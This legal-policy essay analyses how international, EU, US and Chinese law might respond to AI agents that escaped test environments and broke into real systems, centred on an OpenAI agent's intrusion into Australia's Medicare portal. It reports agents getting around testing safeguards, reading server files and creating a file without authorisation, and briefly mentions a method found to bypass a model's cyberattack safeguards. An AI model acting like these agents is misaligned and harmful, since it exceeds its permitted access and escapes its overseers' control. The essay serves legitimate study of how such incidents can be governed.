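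According to the CCDCOE guide, Australia, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Finland, France and the Netherlands accept that the duty is binding. Germany and Japan also accept this. The United States did not endorse a binding duty when it set out its views on international law in cyberspace in 2021.

Sceptics argue that there is too little state practice to support a customary rule, and that the UN experts would not have called the norm voluntary if their governments had felt bound by it. Israel has added that the internet is largely private and decentralised. National computer emergency teams help one another, but Israel regards this cooperation as voluntary and not as evidence of a legal duty.

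Coco and de Souza Dias argue in *‘Cyber Due Diligence’* that a patchwork of older protective obligations already applies, even if states have not agreed to a special cyber rule. ELAC's 2022 University of Oxford report, *Cyber Due Diligence in International Law*, also treats the Corfu Channel principle as one of several existing obligations to prevent, halt and redress cyber harm. The disagreement is over whether a general rule automatically covers a new technology or whether states must show by their practice that they accept the extension.

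For the Corfu Channel duty, the first answer is more convincing. The court described it as an obligation of every state and did not tie it to mines or to the sea. It would be odd if a government were allowed to knowingly tolerate an attack from its territory because the attacker used a computer. The case for applying the whole climate opinion to cyberspace, including its risk assessments and its duty to seek information, is much weaker. Even some states that accept a duty in cyberspace describe it only as a duty to act on what they know.

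### Whether a break-in violates sovereignty

The Corfu Channel duty concerns acts contrary to another state's rights, so Australia would have to name the right that the Medicare break-in infringed. The obvious one is sovereignty, a state's exclusive authority over its territory and government. When the intruder is private, lawyers usually ask whether the state where the act originated would have acted unlawfully by doing the same thing. In the Medicare case, the question is whether the American government would have broken the law by entering the portal itself.

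France holds that a cyberattack by another state on French systems violates its sovereignty. Britain has maintained since 2018 that no separate rule of sovereignty forbids a state from entering foreign computers. It considers such an operation unlawful only if it breaks another rule, chiefly the ban on coercing another state in matters that state is entitled to decide for itself. In 2020 the Pentagon's top lawyer also doubted that there was enough state practice to establish a general prohibition on such operations.

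The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential study by a group of experts, falls between these positions. *Two nodes of interaction* (2026), a post by the international lawyer Tsvetelina van Benthem on the blog EJIL: Talk!, summarises the manual's two grounds for a violation, which are infringement of a state's territorial integrity and interference with inherently governmental functions. The experts agreed that causing physical damage remotely could violate territorial integrity, and that stopping equipment from working sometimes could. They did not agree about operations with slighter effects.

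The best argument against treating every entry as a violation is how states respond to spying. Governments routinely copy secrets from each other's computers, and the victims seldom call this illegal, which suggests they consider it lawful. A supporter of the French view could reply that these states keep quiet because they want to go on spying themselves, so their silence is poor evidence of what they think the law is. Both explanations are plausible, and too little state practice is public to decide between them.

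Van Benthem also asks whether a state can violate sovereignty unintentionally, for example if an AI model it uses for defence mounts an operation abroad without its operators' knowledge. The International Law Commission's articles contain no general requirement of intent and leave the matter to each specific rule. If the rule on sovereignty required intent, it would be as hard to apply to the 2026 incidents as the offences in the cybercrime conventions are.

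### The Medicare portal case

On the known facts, Australia could not attribute the June break-in to the United States. The Indian Express' *An OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website. Why does it matter?* quotes Albanese as saying there was no suggestion of foreign actors and that the agent was part of OpenAI's research. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) also describes the activity as internal training and evaluation. OpenAI is not an organ of the American state, it was not exercising public power, and nobody has produced evidence that the American government instructed or controlled the agent.

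Any claim would therefore have to concern the American government's own failure to act. If a court found that a customary duty applied in cyberspace, the duty would bind the United States even without its endorsement, unless it had persistently objected. The United States is the obvious state to hold responsible because OpenAI is based there. If the agent ran in a data centre in another country, that country might owe a duty as well.

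Australia would then need to show that the agent infringed its rights. In an email quoted by ACS, OpenAI explained that its model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had deleted anything or set up lasting access. Creating a file goes slightly further than spying, because it changes something on a government server. That could be enough on the French view, but not on the British one. Under the Tallinn Manual it is probably not enough, though this is uncertain, because the agent did not stop the portal from working or officials from doing their jobs.

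The harm was also small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes OpenAI as saying that the information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and quotes Marles calling the impact "relatively minor". After describing the impact that way, the Australian government would struggle to persuade a court that the harm was serious. It could try to combine the break-in with others, since under the climate opinion small acts can add up to significant harm, and OpenAI has contacted more than 100 organisations about its agents. But that opinion concerned emissions, which accumulate in a single atmosphere. Minor intrusions into unrelated computers in different countries do not obviously accumulate in the same way.

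The claim is weakest on knowledge. Nothing suggests that the American government knew about the incident in June. Some OpenAI staff had noticed in late May that agents were getting online, but a company's knowledge does not count as its government's. In its own statement of the law, Australia accepts that a state cannot prevent all malicious use of computers on its territory, but expects it to take reasonable steps once it is aware of a wrongful act and able to end it. Australia could argue that the American government should have known, but as of June no AI agent was publicly known to have broken into a government website. The Just Security post adds that states are usually responsible for foreseeable harm, while an agent's actions may be unpredictable.

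The United States had more than enough capacity to act, but that does not help Australia if the American government had no reason to act. Australia would very probably lose. An argument based on the late notification, which Albanese called unacceptable, would do no better. Any customary duty to notify would fall on the American government, so OpenAI's delay would not breach it unless the government knew about the incident.

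The American government has known about this since September. Under the jurists' 1924 advice on the murders in Greece, a state must also pursue those responsible for a crime. That could mean investigating what OpenAI's staff knew and helping the Australian inquiry, but not necessarily prosecuting anyone, because there are doubts about intent.

### If the facts were different

Suppose OpenAI had told the American government in late May that its agents had reached the internet. A strict lawyer would distinguish this from Albania's case, because Albania knew about an actual minefield, whereas the American government would have known only that an attack might happen. The court's 2007 judgment on the genocide in Bosnia gives some support to a broader reading. It held that the duty to prevent genocide arose once a state knew, or should normally have known, of a serious risk. That duty came from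 a particular treaty, but the reasoning suits AI agents. The Medicare break-in took about an hour, so a government that waited to learn of a specific attack would be too late to stop it.

On the broader reading, the government would have had to act reasonably on the information. It could have asked how the agents got out, insisted that OpenAI close the gap before continuing, or warned other governments. If it had acted reasonably and an agent had still reached Australia, it would not have breached the duty, because due diligence requires reasonable effort, not success. If it had done nothing, Australia could prove the failure, but the minor harm and the doubt about sovereignty would still be obstacles to its claim.

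Any new incident would already come close to this version, because no government with a frontier developer on its territory can now credibly say it is unaware of the risk. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their first break-ins in July, and *OpenAI's agent hacked into an Australian government website* (Moon, 2026) reported in September that more cases had come to light.

The dispute would be different if the harm were grave but came without warning. If the agent had disabled the computers that pay Medicare benefits, so that patients went without treatment, most governments that recognise a rule of sovereignty would probably see a violation. Britain might still ask whether anyone had coerced Australia. A claim based on the Corfu Channel judgment would still fail, because the seriousness of the harm would not show that the American government knew anything beforehand.

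Australia would have a better chance with the standard in the climate opinion. It could argue that the possible harm was so severe that even a modest probability called for precautions, and that a country with several frontier developers should have had a way to find out about dangerous tests. The United States would reply that this standard does not apply to computers and that nobody could have foreseen such an attack in June. The first reply is serious, but the second would be much weaker for an attack after July.

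Australia would have a strong claim if the American government had known of earlier escapes and done nothing, and the harm was grave. The United States would be responsible for its inaction, not for the attack itself, which could affect how much it had to pay. In the Bosnian case, the court awarded no financial compensation for Serbia's failure to prevent the genocide, because it was not certain enough that Serbia could have averted it. Australia would similarly face the question of whether American action would have stopped the agent.

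### Whether the duty could keep a system offline

Due diligence normally leaves the choice of measures to the state. A government worried about AI agents could require better containment, constant monitoring or quick reporting, and would meet its duty if these measures were reasonable for the level of risk. None of the judgments implies a general duty to keep frontier models off public networks.

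The duty could require a state to disconnect a particular system if the government knew that it had repeatedly broken out, that it could cause grave harm abroad, and that no milder measure would contain it. Leaving the system online would then be hard to reconcile with reasonable care. No court has ordered a state to disconnect an AI system on these grounds, but the reasoning would be ordinary, since the same standard could require a state to shut down a factory that kept poisoning a neighbouring state's river.

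The argument is strongest for training and testing. In the climate opinion, the court expects states to use readily available technology and says non-binding standards and recommended practices can help define due care. OpenAI has trained its frontier models without live internet access since October, so a government could hardly claim that it was impossible to require the same for a model that had already escaped. But one company's policy is not yet an industry standard, and a stored copy of the web may not suit every test.

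A model that the public already uses is a harder case, because disconnecting it would end a service that many people rely on, and a government could often remove the danger by restricting the model's tools or the sites it may enter. If a developer planned to publish a model's weights, the state would have to act before publication. In every case the duty to keep a system offline would last only as long as the danger, so the state could allow the system back online once the developer had fixed the problem and shown that the fix worked.

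## National controls on online access and the international law that limits them

International law seldom requires a government to keep an AI system offline, but governments can restrict access to one under their own laws. The European Union sets conditions for every developer that offers a model to people in its territory. China registers public AI services and can block foreign ones that break its rules. In June 2026 the United States used an export law to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and customers worldwide lost access to them. Governments that impose such restrictions must still comply with their treaty commitments on trade in services and freedom of expression.

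### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, applies to developers anywhere in the world once they place a model on the EU market. A developer does this when it first supplies the model for use in the EU in the course of business, even for free. The Act's preamble gives access through a programming interface and direct downloads as examples. A model that runs only on computers in the United States is therefore on the EU market once its developer offers it to customers in France. A developer that does not want the Act's duties can clearly exclude the EU from its offer.

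According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the rules also cover a model that a company uses for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A research model that wrote much of the code behind a commercial chatbot might meet this test even if no customer used the model itself.

The strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a hundred times the threshold at which the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose. The Commission counts loss of control over a model as a systemic risk. Developers of these models must test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, and secure the model against theft. They must also report serious incidents "without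 undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. A voluntary code of practice suggests reporting a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. OpenAI emailed Australia about four weeks after it logged the Medicare incident.

None of these duties forbids a developer to connect a model to the internet. But since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers work well against a service with European customers, but less well against an agent that a developer runs from a data centre in California to visit European websites for its own business. The Act covers foreign AI systems whose output people use in the EU, but the drafters were thinking of European companies that contract work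 out to such systems, not of agents that visit European websites for a foreign developer.

The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model comes onto the market. This exclusion is wider than the one in the Framework Convention on AI, because it does not depend on whether a test could interfere with anyone's rights. OpenAI's July test, which used an unreleased main model in a supposedly closed environment, probably falls within it. The exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions, outside a laboratory or simulation. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was working on the live web, so a similar incident at a European health ministry might count as such a test. Even then, losing the exclusion would have little effect, because the Act's detailed rules on real-world tests concern only high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications.

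Developers also test models that they already sell, and the exclusion does not cover those tests. If Claude Opus 4.7 was available in the EU when it attacked a real company during a test, Anthropic had to consider whether the incident was serious enough to report.

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, as SCAI's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* confirms. Models that were on the market before that date have until August 2, 2027 to comply. In July 2026, the EU postponed other parts of the Act through an amending regulation, which the law firm Cooley (2026) lists as in force since July 27. The delay matters little for frontier models because the dates for their own rules did not change. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new deadlines for high-risk systems as 2027 and 2028 and notes that the AI Office gained a larger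 role in enforcement. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives December 2, 2027 as the deadline for the high-risk uses that the Act lists by name.

### How the United States switched off two models

American export law controls goods, software and technical knowledge that leave the country. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department applied it to the use of a model over the internet. In a letter to Anthropic, the department required a licence before any foreign national could access Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released to the public, or its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply. It could not check users' nationality quickly enough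 to block only foreign nationals. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* mentions reports that Anthropic had as little as ninety minutes to comply.

Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that the method could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the safeguards or pull the model. Anthropic replied that the method had found a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find.

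On June 26 the department exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the controls, but only for Mythos 5. It then lifted the controls altogether, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, nineteen days after the order. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Anthropic had accepted conditions, including that it proactively detect and address security risks. The Atlantic Council adds that Anthropic agreed to coordinate with the government on future models and to restrict Mythos 5 to approved American organisations, and that the two sides negotiated all this in private.

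Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets it tell a company that it needs a licence because there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The second ground is a poor fit for a worldwide order, which also covers people with no connection to those services, such as a Canadian accountant using Fable 5.

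In a letter released by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), members of Congress also questioned the procedure, asking whether the department had gone through the interagency process and given the public notice that the first ground seems to require. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one.

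It is less clear whether someone who uses a model from abroad receives an export, since the user sends a prompt and gets an answer while the weights stay on the company's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the government stretches the regulations considerably by treating such access as an export. Under the regulations, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if the exporter "releases" the technology. The bureau explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. The same rule excludes compiled programs, although an expert can, with much effort, work back from a compiled program to its source code. A competitor can similarly extract some of a model's abilities by training a new model on large numbers of its answers, which engineers call distillation.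 If the possibility of recovering source code does not make the use of a program a release, the possibility of distillation should not make the use of a model a release.

Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give the Bureau of Industry and Security power over remote access. The bill would be unnecessary if the bureau already had that power.

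Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and a model's answer could be such information if it helped someone build a tool for cyberattacks. That would justify controlling particular answers, but it would justify banning all use by foreigners only if Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed. The order probably exceeded the department's powers as it applied to ordinary users. The department had a stronger case for restricting foreign employees who could copy the weights, since the weights are the technology itself.

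No court decided the matter. Sawicki (2026) reported in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* that Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued the government over the order but dropped the case after the department lifted it. The order may therefore have a longer effect as a threat than as a precedent. A June executive order had set up a nominally voluntary scheme under which companies show the government new models before release. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the export controls effectively turned this scheme into a licensing system. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that, as of October, the government had still not published the scheme's terms.

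### Remote use of American chips

The United States also regulated remote access to the chips that run AI models, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19. Chinese companies could not buy the most advanced American chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in data centres elsewhere, particularly in Southeast Asia, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use advanced chips to provide significant computing power to a company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

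The threshold is about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule adds up the capacity of linked data centres, so companies cannot avoid the threshold by spreading work among them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a later change of use also needs a licence, even if the chips' current holder had no part in the original export. A data centre operator in Malaysia may therefore need a US licence before taking on a large Chinese customer. Operators that already served such customers got 90 days to obtain one. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the requirement covers computing power that others use to train or supply models for the restricted companies.

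The bureau had previously advised that a company providing computing capacity is not exporting anything to its customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the rule a significant exception to that advice. The bureau says the restriction has applied since 2023, which will surprise companies that relied on its earlier advice.

The rule limits who can train and run large models, but not what a developer may connect to the internet. A Chinese company with enough chips of its own can put an agent online without an American licence. The rule also removed model weights from the list of controlled items. The Biden administration had added them in January 2025, but that control never took effect. Reddie notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) that the list never covered published weights. The United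 States could therefore switch off a closed model within hours, but nothing on its control list would stop a developer from publishing a model's weights.

Other states may object to the rule's reach. International law lets a state regulate its own companies and activities on its own territory, but this rule applies American law to chips in foreign data centres that foreigners own and operate. The United States made a similar claim in 1982, when it forbade European companies to supply equipment based on American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community protested that this violated international law, and the United States withdrew the measure within months without conceding that it was unlawful. American officials cannot inspect or close a data centre in Malaysia without Malaysia's consent, so the rule depends on the threat of withholding future chips.

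### China's rules on public AI services

A 1996 State Council regulation requires computer networks in China to route international traffic through state gateways and forbids anyone to set up other channels. Authorities can filter foreign websites at these gateways. ChatGPT has never been officially available in mainland China.

China's main rules on AI services are the interim measures on generative AI that the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other authorities brought into force in August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, wherever the provider is based. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the Cyberspace Administration can have other authorities block it by technical means.

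China's measures on generative AI define it by its ability to produce text, images and other content, so they also cover an agent built on a language model when a company offers it to the Chinese public. The measures deal mostly with training data and the content of answers, which makes them less suited to regulating what an agent does on other people's websites. The Cybersecurity Law fills part of this gap by forbidding intrusions into other people's networks. Amendments in force since January 2026 also allow the police to freeze the assets of foreigners whose activities seriously endanger Chinese networks.

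The 2023 measures do not apply to companies and institutes that develop AI without offering it to the Chinese public. A closed test like OpenAI's in July would therefore have been exempt in China, as it probably was in the EU. The American order of June would not have prevented it either, if the testers were American.

### When a ban breaks trade law

A government that wants to keep a foreign AI service out of its country entirely may be constrained by the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), which binds all 166 members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), including the United States, China and the EU. Each member has a schedule of the service sectors it opens to foreign suppliers. In those sectors, Article XVI forbids certain limits on market access, such as caps on the number of suppliers or the amount of service they may provide, unless the member reserved the right to impose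 them.

In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body held that a ban on remote supply amounts to a quota of zero in a sector that a state has fully opened. Antigua and Barbuda, a small Caribbean state with an online betting industry, had complained about American laws that kept its companies from taking bets over the internet. The United States argued that its laws set no numerical limit and only prohibited a kind of activity, but the Appellate Body rejected that argument.

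The ruling helps an AI company's home state only if the banning state has opened the relevant sector. Most schedules date from the 1990s, and none mentions AI. The closest entry is computer and related services, which includes data processing, and both the United States and the EU have opened it to cross-border supply. The Appellate Body has read old entries broadly, finding gambling in the American schedule under "other recreational services" and, in 2009, online music in a Chinese entry on the distribution of sound recordings. A chatbot would probably count as a computer service, but China could argue that it belongs under value-added telecommunications, which China's schedule opens only to joint ventures with Chinese partners.

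GATS treats a safety standard differently from a ban on remote supply. If a government admits every agent that passes a test for staying out of private systems, it is setting a standard, not a quota, and GATS mainly requires it to apply that standard reasonably and impartially. Critics of the gambling ruling said it blurred this distinction, because many standards exclude some suppliers completely. A government can reduce its risk of breaching GATS by stating what an agent must be able to do and letting any supplier try to meet that condition.

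Under Article II of GATS, a member must treat suppliers from all other members alike, even in sectors it has not opened. A ban on Chinese chatbots but not comparable American ones would break this rule unless an exception applied.

The general exceptions in Article XIV let a state restrict services when necessary to protect public morals, public order or human life, or to enforce laws on matters such as privacy. Italy's data protection authority could have relied on the exception for enforcing privacy laws when it made OpenAI suspend ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in 2023, and when it ordered a block on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in 2025. Break-ins by AI agents fit best under public order, which requires a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. An intrusion that shut down a hospital would qualify, but the Medicare incident alone probably would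 not.

A measure is necessary if no less restrictive one would reasonably achieve its aim. In the gambling case, the United States passed this test because it had serious concerns about fraud, money laundering and under-age gambling. It lost on the last condition in Article XIV, which forbids arbitrary discrimination and disguised protection of local business. An American statute on horse racing appeared to let domestic companies take bets remotely, and the United States could not show that the ban applied equally to them. A country that banned foreign AI agents but allowed its own to operate online would lose for the same reason.

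Article XIV bis contains a separate exception for national security. It covers any action that a state "considers necessary" for its essential security interests, but only in listed circumstances. The relevant one is war or another emergency in international relations. The United States maintains that each state decides for itself whether the exception applies. A WTO panel rejected this view in 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia under the matching article of the agreement on goods. It held that a panel can check whether an emergency exists and whether the measure has a plausible connection to it. On this reading, the exception could cover a ban on an AI service that a hostile government was using for attacks during a serious crisis. It would probably not cover a ban prompted only by a private company's careless test, because such a test is unlikely to count as an emergency in international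 relations.

The market access rules in GATS protect foreign suppliers who want to enter a market, but they do not protect customers from a government that stops its own companies from exporting. The order of June 12, which kept an American supplier from serving foreigners, was a restriction of this kind. GATT, which covers goods such as chips, does restrict export bans, and China filed a WTO complaint against American chip controls in December 2022. The United States answered that national security was not a matter for the WTO. The Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear appeals since 2019, so a state that loses before a panel can usually block the result by appealing.

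### Freedom of expression

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers" and through any medium. More than 170 states have joined the covenant, including the United States and Australia. China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it.

The right belongs to people, so neither a model nor the company that owns it can complain to the Human Rights Committee, the group of experts that monitors the covenant. The model's users are in a better position, because somebody who asks a chatbot about a disease or a law is seeking information, and a ban takes away one way of getting it. A government could answer that people have no right to a particular product and can look things up elsewhere. That is a fair answer to a complaint about a single model, but a much weaker defense of a ban on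 all foreign chatbots, especially where the remaining services are censored.

A state may restrict the right only if the restriction is provided for by law, pursues one of the listed aims, such as national security or public order, and is necessary. In its general comment of 2011, the committee explained that the law must be public and precise and may not give officials unlimited discretion. The government must show a specific threat and a direct connection between the expression and the threat, and it must choose the least intrusive measure that works. The committee considers general bans on particular websites and systems incompatible with the covenant, because restrictions should normally concern particular content. The committee's general comments do not bind governments, but courts often follow them. The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar conclusion in 2012, when it held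 that Turkey had violated freedom of expression by blocking all of Google Sites to prevent access to one page.

The order of June 12 does poorly on the first condition, because the government acted through a confidential letter, under regulations that its own agency had long read as not covering remote use. Its aim, national security, is one the covenant accepts as legitimate. Anthropic's argument that other public models could do the same affects the question of necessity in two ways. If users could switch to an equally capable model, they lost little when Fable 5 disappeared, but an attacker could switch too, so the ban achieved little. The order also treated people inside the United States differently according to their nationality, although the covenant protects everyone on a state's territory. Users abroad would find it harder to rely on the covenant, because the United States has always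 denied that it has obligations under it towards people outside its territory.

The government's best defence is that it was restricting a tool for breaking into computers, not expression. Americans had this argument in the 1990s, when the government applied weapons export controls to encryption software and courts began to recognise computer code as speech. The EFF, an American digital rights group, sees the same constitutional problem in the controls on AI models, although it accepts that real cybersecurity risks may justify limited regulation. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but would still build protections for speech into any licensing system. Such protections are sensible for services as well, because banning a model that can find flaws in software also stops people from using it to ask about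 history.

### What a lawful ban would need

A government in Australia's position that wanted to keep out a foreign company's web agents after several break-ins would first need a published law specifying which authority may act and on what evidence. The law would be precise enough if it allowed the authority to exclude any agent that has repeatedly entered non-public systems, but probably not if it allowed the authority to exclude AI that endangers the national interest.

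The law would have to apply on the same terms to Australian agents and to agents from every other country. This is a drawback because a government may be reluctant to shut down a local company for a fault that it would punish in a foreign one. The authority would also need evidence of a serious threat. One minor intrusion would be weak evidence, but a record of similar break-ins, with proof that the developer had failed to fix the cause, could be enough.

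Before banning anything, the authority would have to consider less restrictive measures. It could order the developer to keep its agents off government websites, or to let them read pages but not submit data. If that failed, it could ban the agents but leave the company's ordinary chatbot online. That would answer most of the objection under Article 19, since people could still ask the chatbot questions, and it would make the ban easier to defend as necessary under GATS.

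The company should get the reasons in writing and be able to challenge the decision in court, and GATS requires a prompt and impartial review of such decisions. In an emergency, the authority could act first and explain within days. A fixed end date, with renewal only if the danger persisted, would also help. The Commerce Department's order lasted less than three weeks, which limited the damage, but nobody outside the negotiations knew what Anthropic had to do to end it. If Australia enforced its ban by suspending traffic, the ITU constitution would also require it to give notice.

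A government that regulated training and testing instead would face few of these obstacles. It could require every developer on its territory to keep frontier models off the live internet until the models had passed a containment test, much as OpenAI has done voluntarily since October. This would not deprive foreign suppliers of customers or the public of sources of information. But the rule would apply only within that country's territory, so a developer that found it too strict could move its training to a country without one.

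## What governments and companies have promised without binding themselves

In the autumn of 2026, governments obtained several promises from AI developers and made a few to one another. None is legally binding, and none commits anyone to keep a frontier model off public networks. But two of them, the White House accord of September 29 and the Paris Declaration of November 9, each contain a sentence relevant to connecting models to these networks.

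### The Seoul commitments and the Call for Control

Many of the later promises resemble the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and one Chinese company, Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. In principle that could keep a model offline, but each company set its own thresholds and judged whether a model had crossed one. The text includes no provision on network access. Several companies missed the February 2025 deadline for publishing their frameworks.

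On September 21, 2026, two months after the Hugging Face break-in came to light, a group of political leaders published a short appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It refers to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. It asks companies for safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. It also asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

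The September 21 list of signatories has 22 names but represents 20 countries, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen is president of the European Commission. The countries include Germany, Canada, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Albanese was also on the list, and two days later he told the public about the Medicare break-in. The United States, China, Britain, France and Japan were not on the list, though leaders of other countries could still add their names.

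The leaders asked for much more than they promised. No government committed to doing anything by a particular date, and it is unclear who would make the testing mandatory. More testing would also give agents more opportunities to get out unless developers isolated their test environments better, which the Call does not ask them to do. The July break-in and the three Anthropic incidents all happened during tests.

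### The Security Council meeting

Two days later the subject reached the UN Security Council. The Council can bind every UN member, but only through a resolution that none of its five permanent members vetoes. France, which held the presidency, had called a briefing, where members speak but do not vote. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), it was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that AI makes cyber, biological and chemical expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain, which would bring AI within the Council's responsibility for international peace and security.

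Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, represented the United States. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* quotes him as rejecting a global regulator and telling the other members that American legislators would make rules for Americans and that each of them should do the same for their own people. The United States was objecting to international rules, and its argument leaves any country free to restrict the connection of AI systems to public networks at home.

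China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, adds that he called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and invited countries to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new intergovernmental body in Shanghai. Fu also defended every country's right to choose its own AI products. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* interprets Fu's attack on exclusive technology clubs as aimed at the United States. At another Council debate in November, covered in Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026), Fu warned against stretching the idea of national security and putting up technological barriers. China might well raise the same objection to a rule on connection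 that only American laboratories could easily meet. China also risks little by favouring a UN role while the United States is certain to block one.

Britain convened the Council's first meeting on AI in 2023. The clearest evidence of its position in 2026 is that it signed the Paris Declaration but not the Call for Control.

The company leaders at the UN meeting were more willing to accept international rules than the American government was. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, a fast system for reporting incidents, and secure channels for sharing information about vulnerabilities. He also said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align them, monitor them, and keep them safe. Dario Amodei,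 the head of Anthropic, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways to verify commitments. He also proposed global testing standards and a system for notifying governments of incidents that matter for world security.

Neither company proposed keeping any model off the internet, unsurprisingly, since both earn their money from models that customers reach online. But their proposals on reporting would have helped Australia, which did not learn of the Medicare break-in for nearly three months.

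Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, gave the Council a reason to be cautious about restricting models. According to the Indian Express, he said the company had used a Chinese AI model to fight off OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools had more restrictions. Defenders need capable models at short notice, so a rule that kept such models away from networks would have to exempt defenders like Hugging Face or leave them worse off than their attackers.

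### The American–Chinese incident channel

Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. According to a White House fact sheet quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI, with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents. The quoted passage gives no date for the channel and does not define an incident. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that China's foreign ministry confirmed the channel in a one-page statement. The same statement mentions a planned memorandum on crisis communication between the two armed forces.

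The leaders' public statements had a different emphasis. Hindustan Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* quotes Xi as saying that AI must always stay under human control. It also quotes a post Trump wrote before the summit about wanting to leave the subject exactly where it was. After the summit, Trump told reporters that the United States would not slow down and, because it was well ahead, would rather not open up its technology to China. An incident channel is compatible with these statements because it doesn't require either government to slow down or reveal how its models work.

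The channel could be useful if an agent crossed from one country to the other. A Chinese ministry that found an unknown agent in its systems could use it to ask whether the agent was American, and might be less inclined to treat the intrusion as a deliberate attack. The published wording does not oblige either side to answer, to disconnect the agent or to warn the other before an agent arrives. The channel also helps only if the government being asked can quickly find out where the agent came from. In June, OpenAI itself did not yet know that its agent had visited the Medicare portal.

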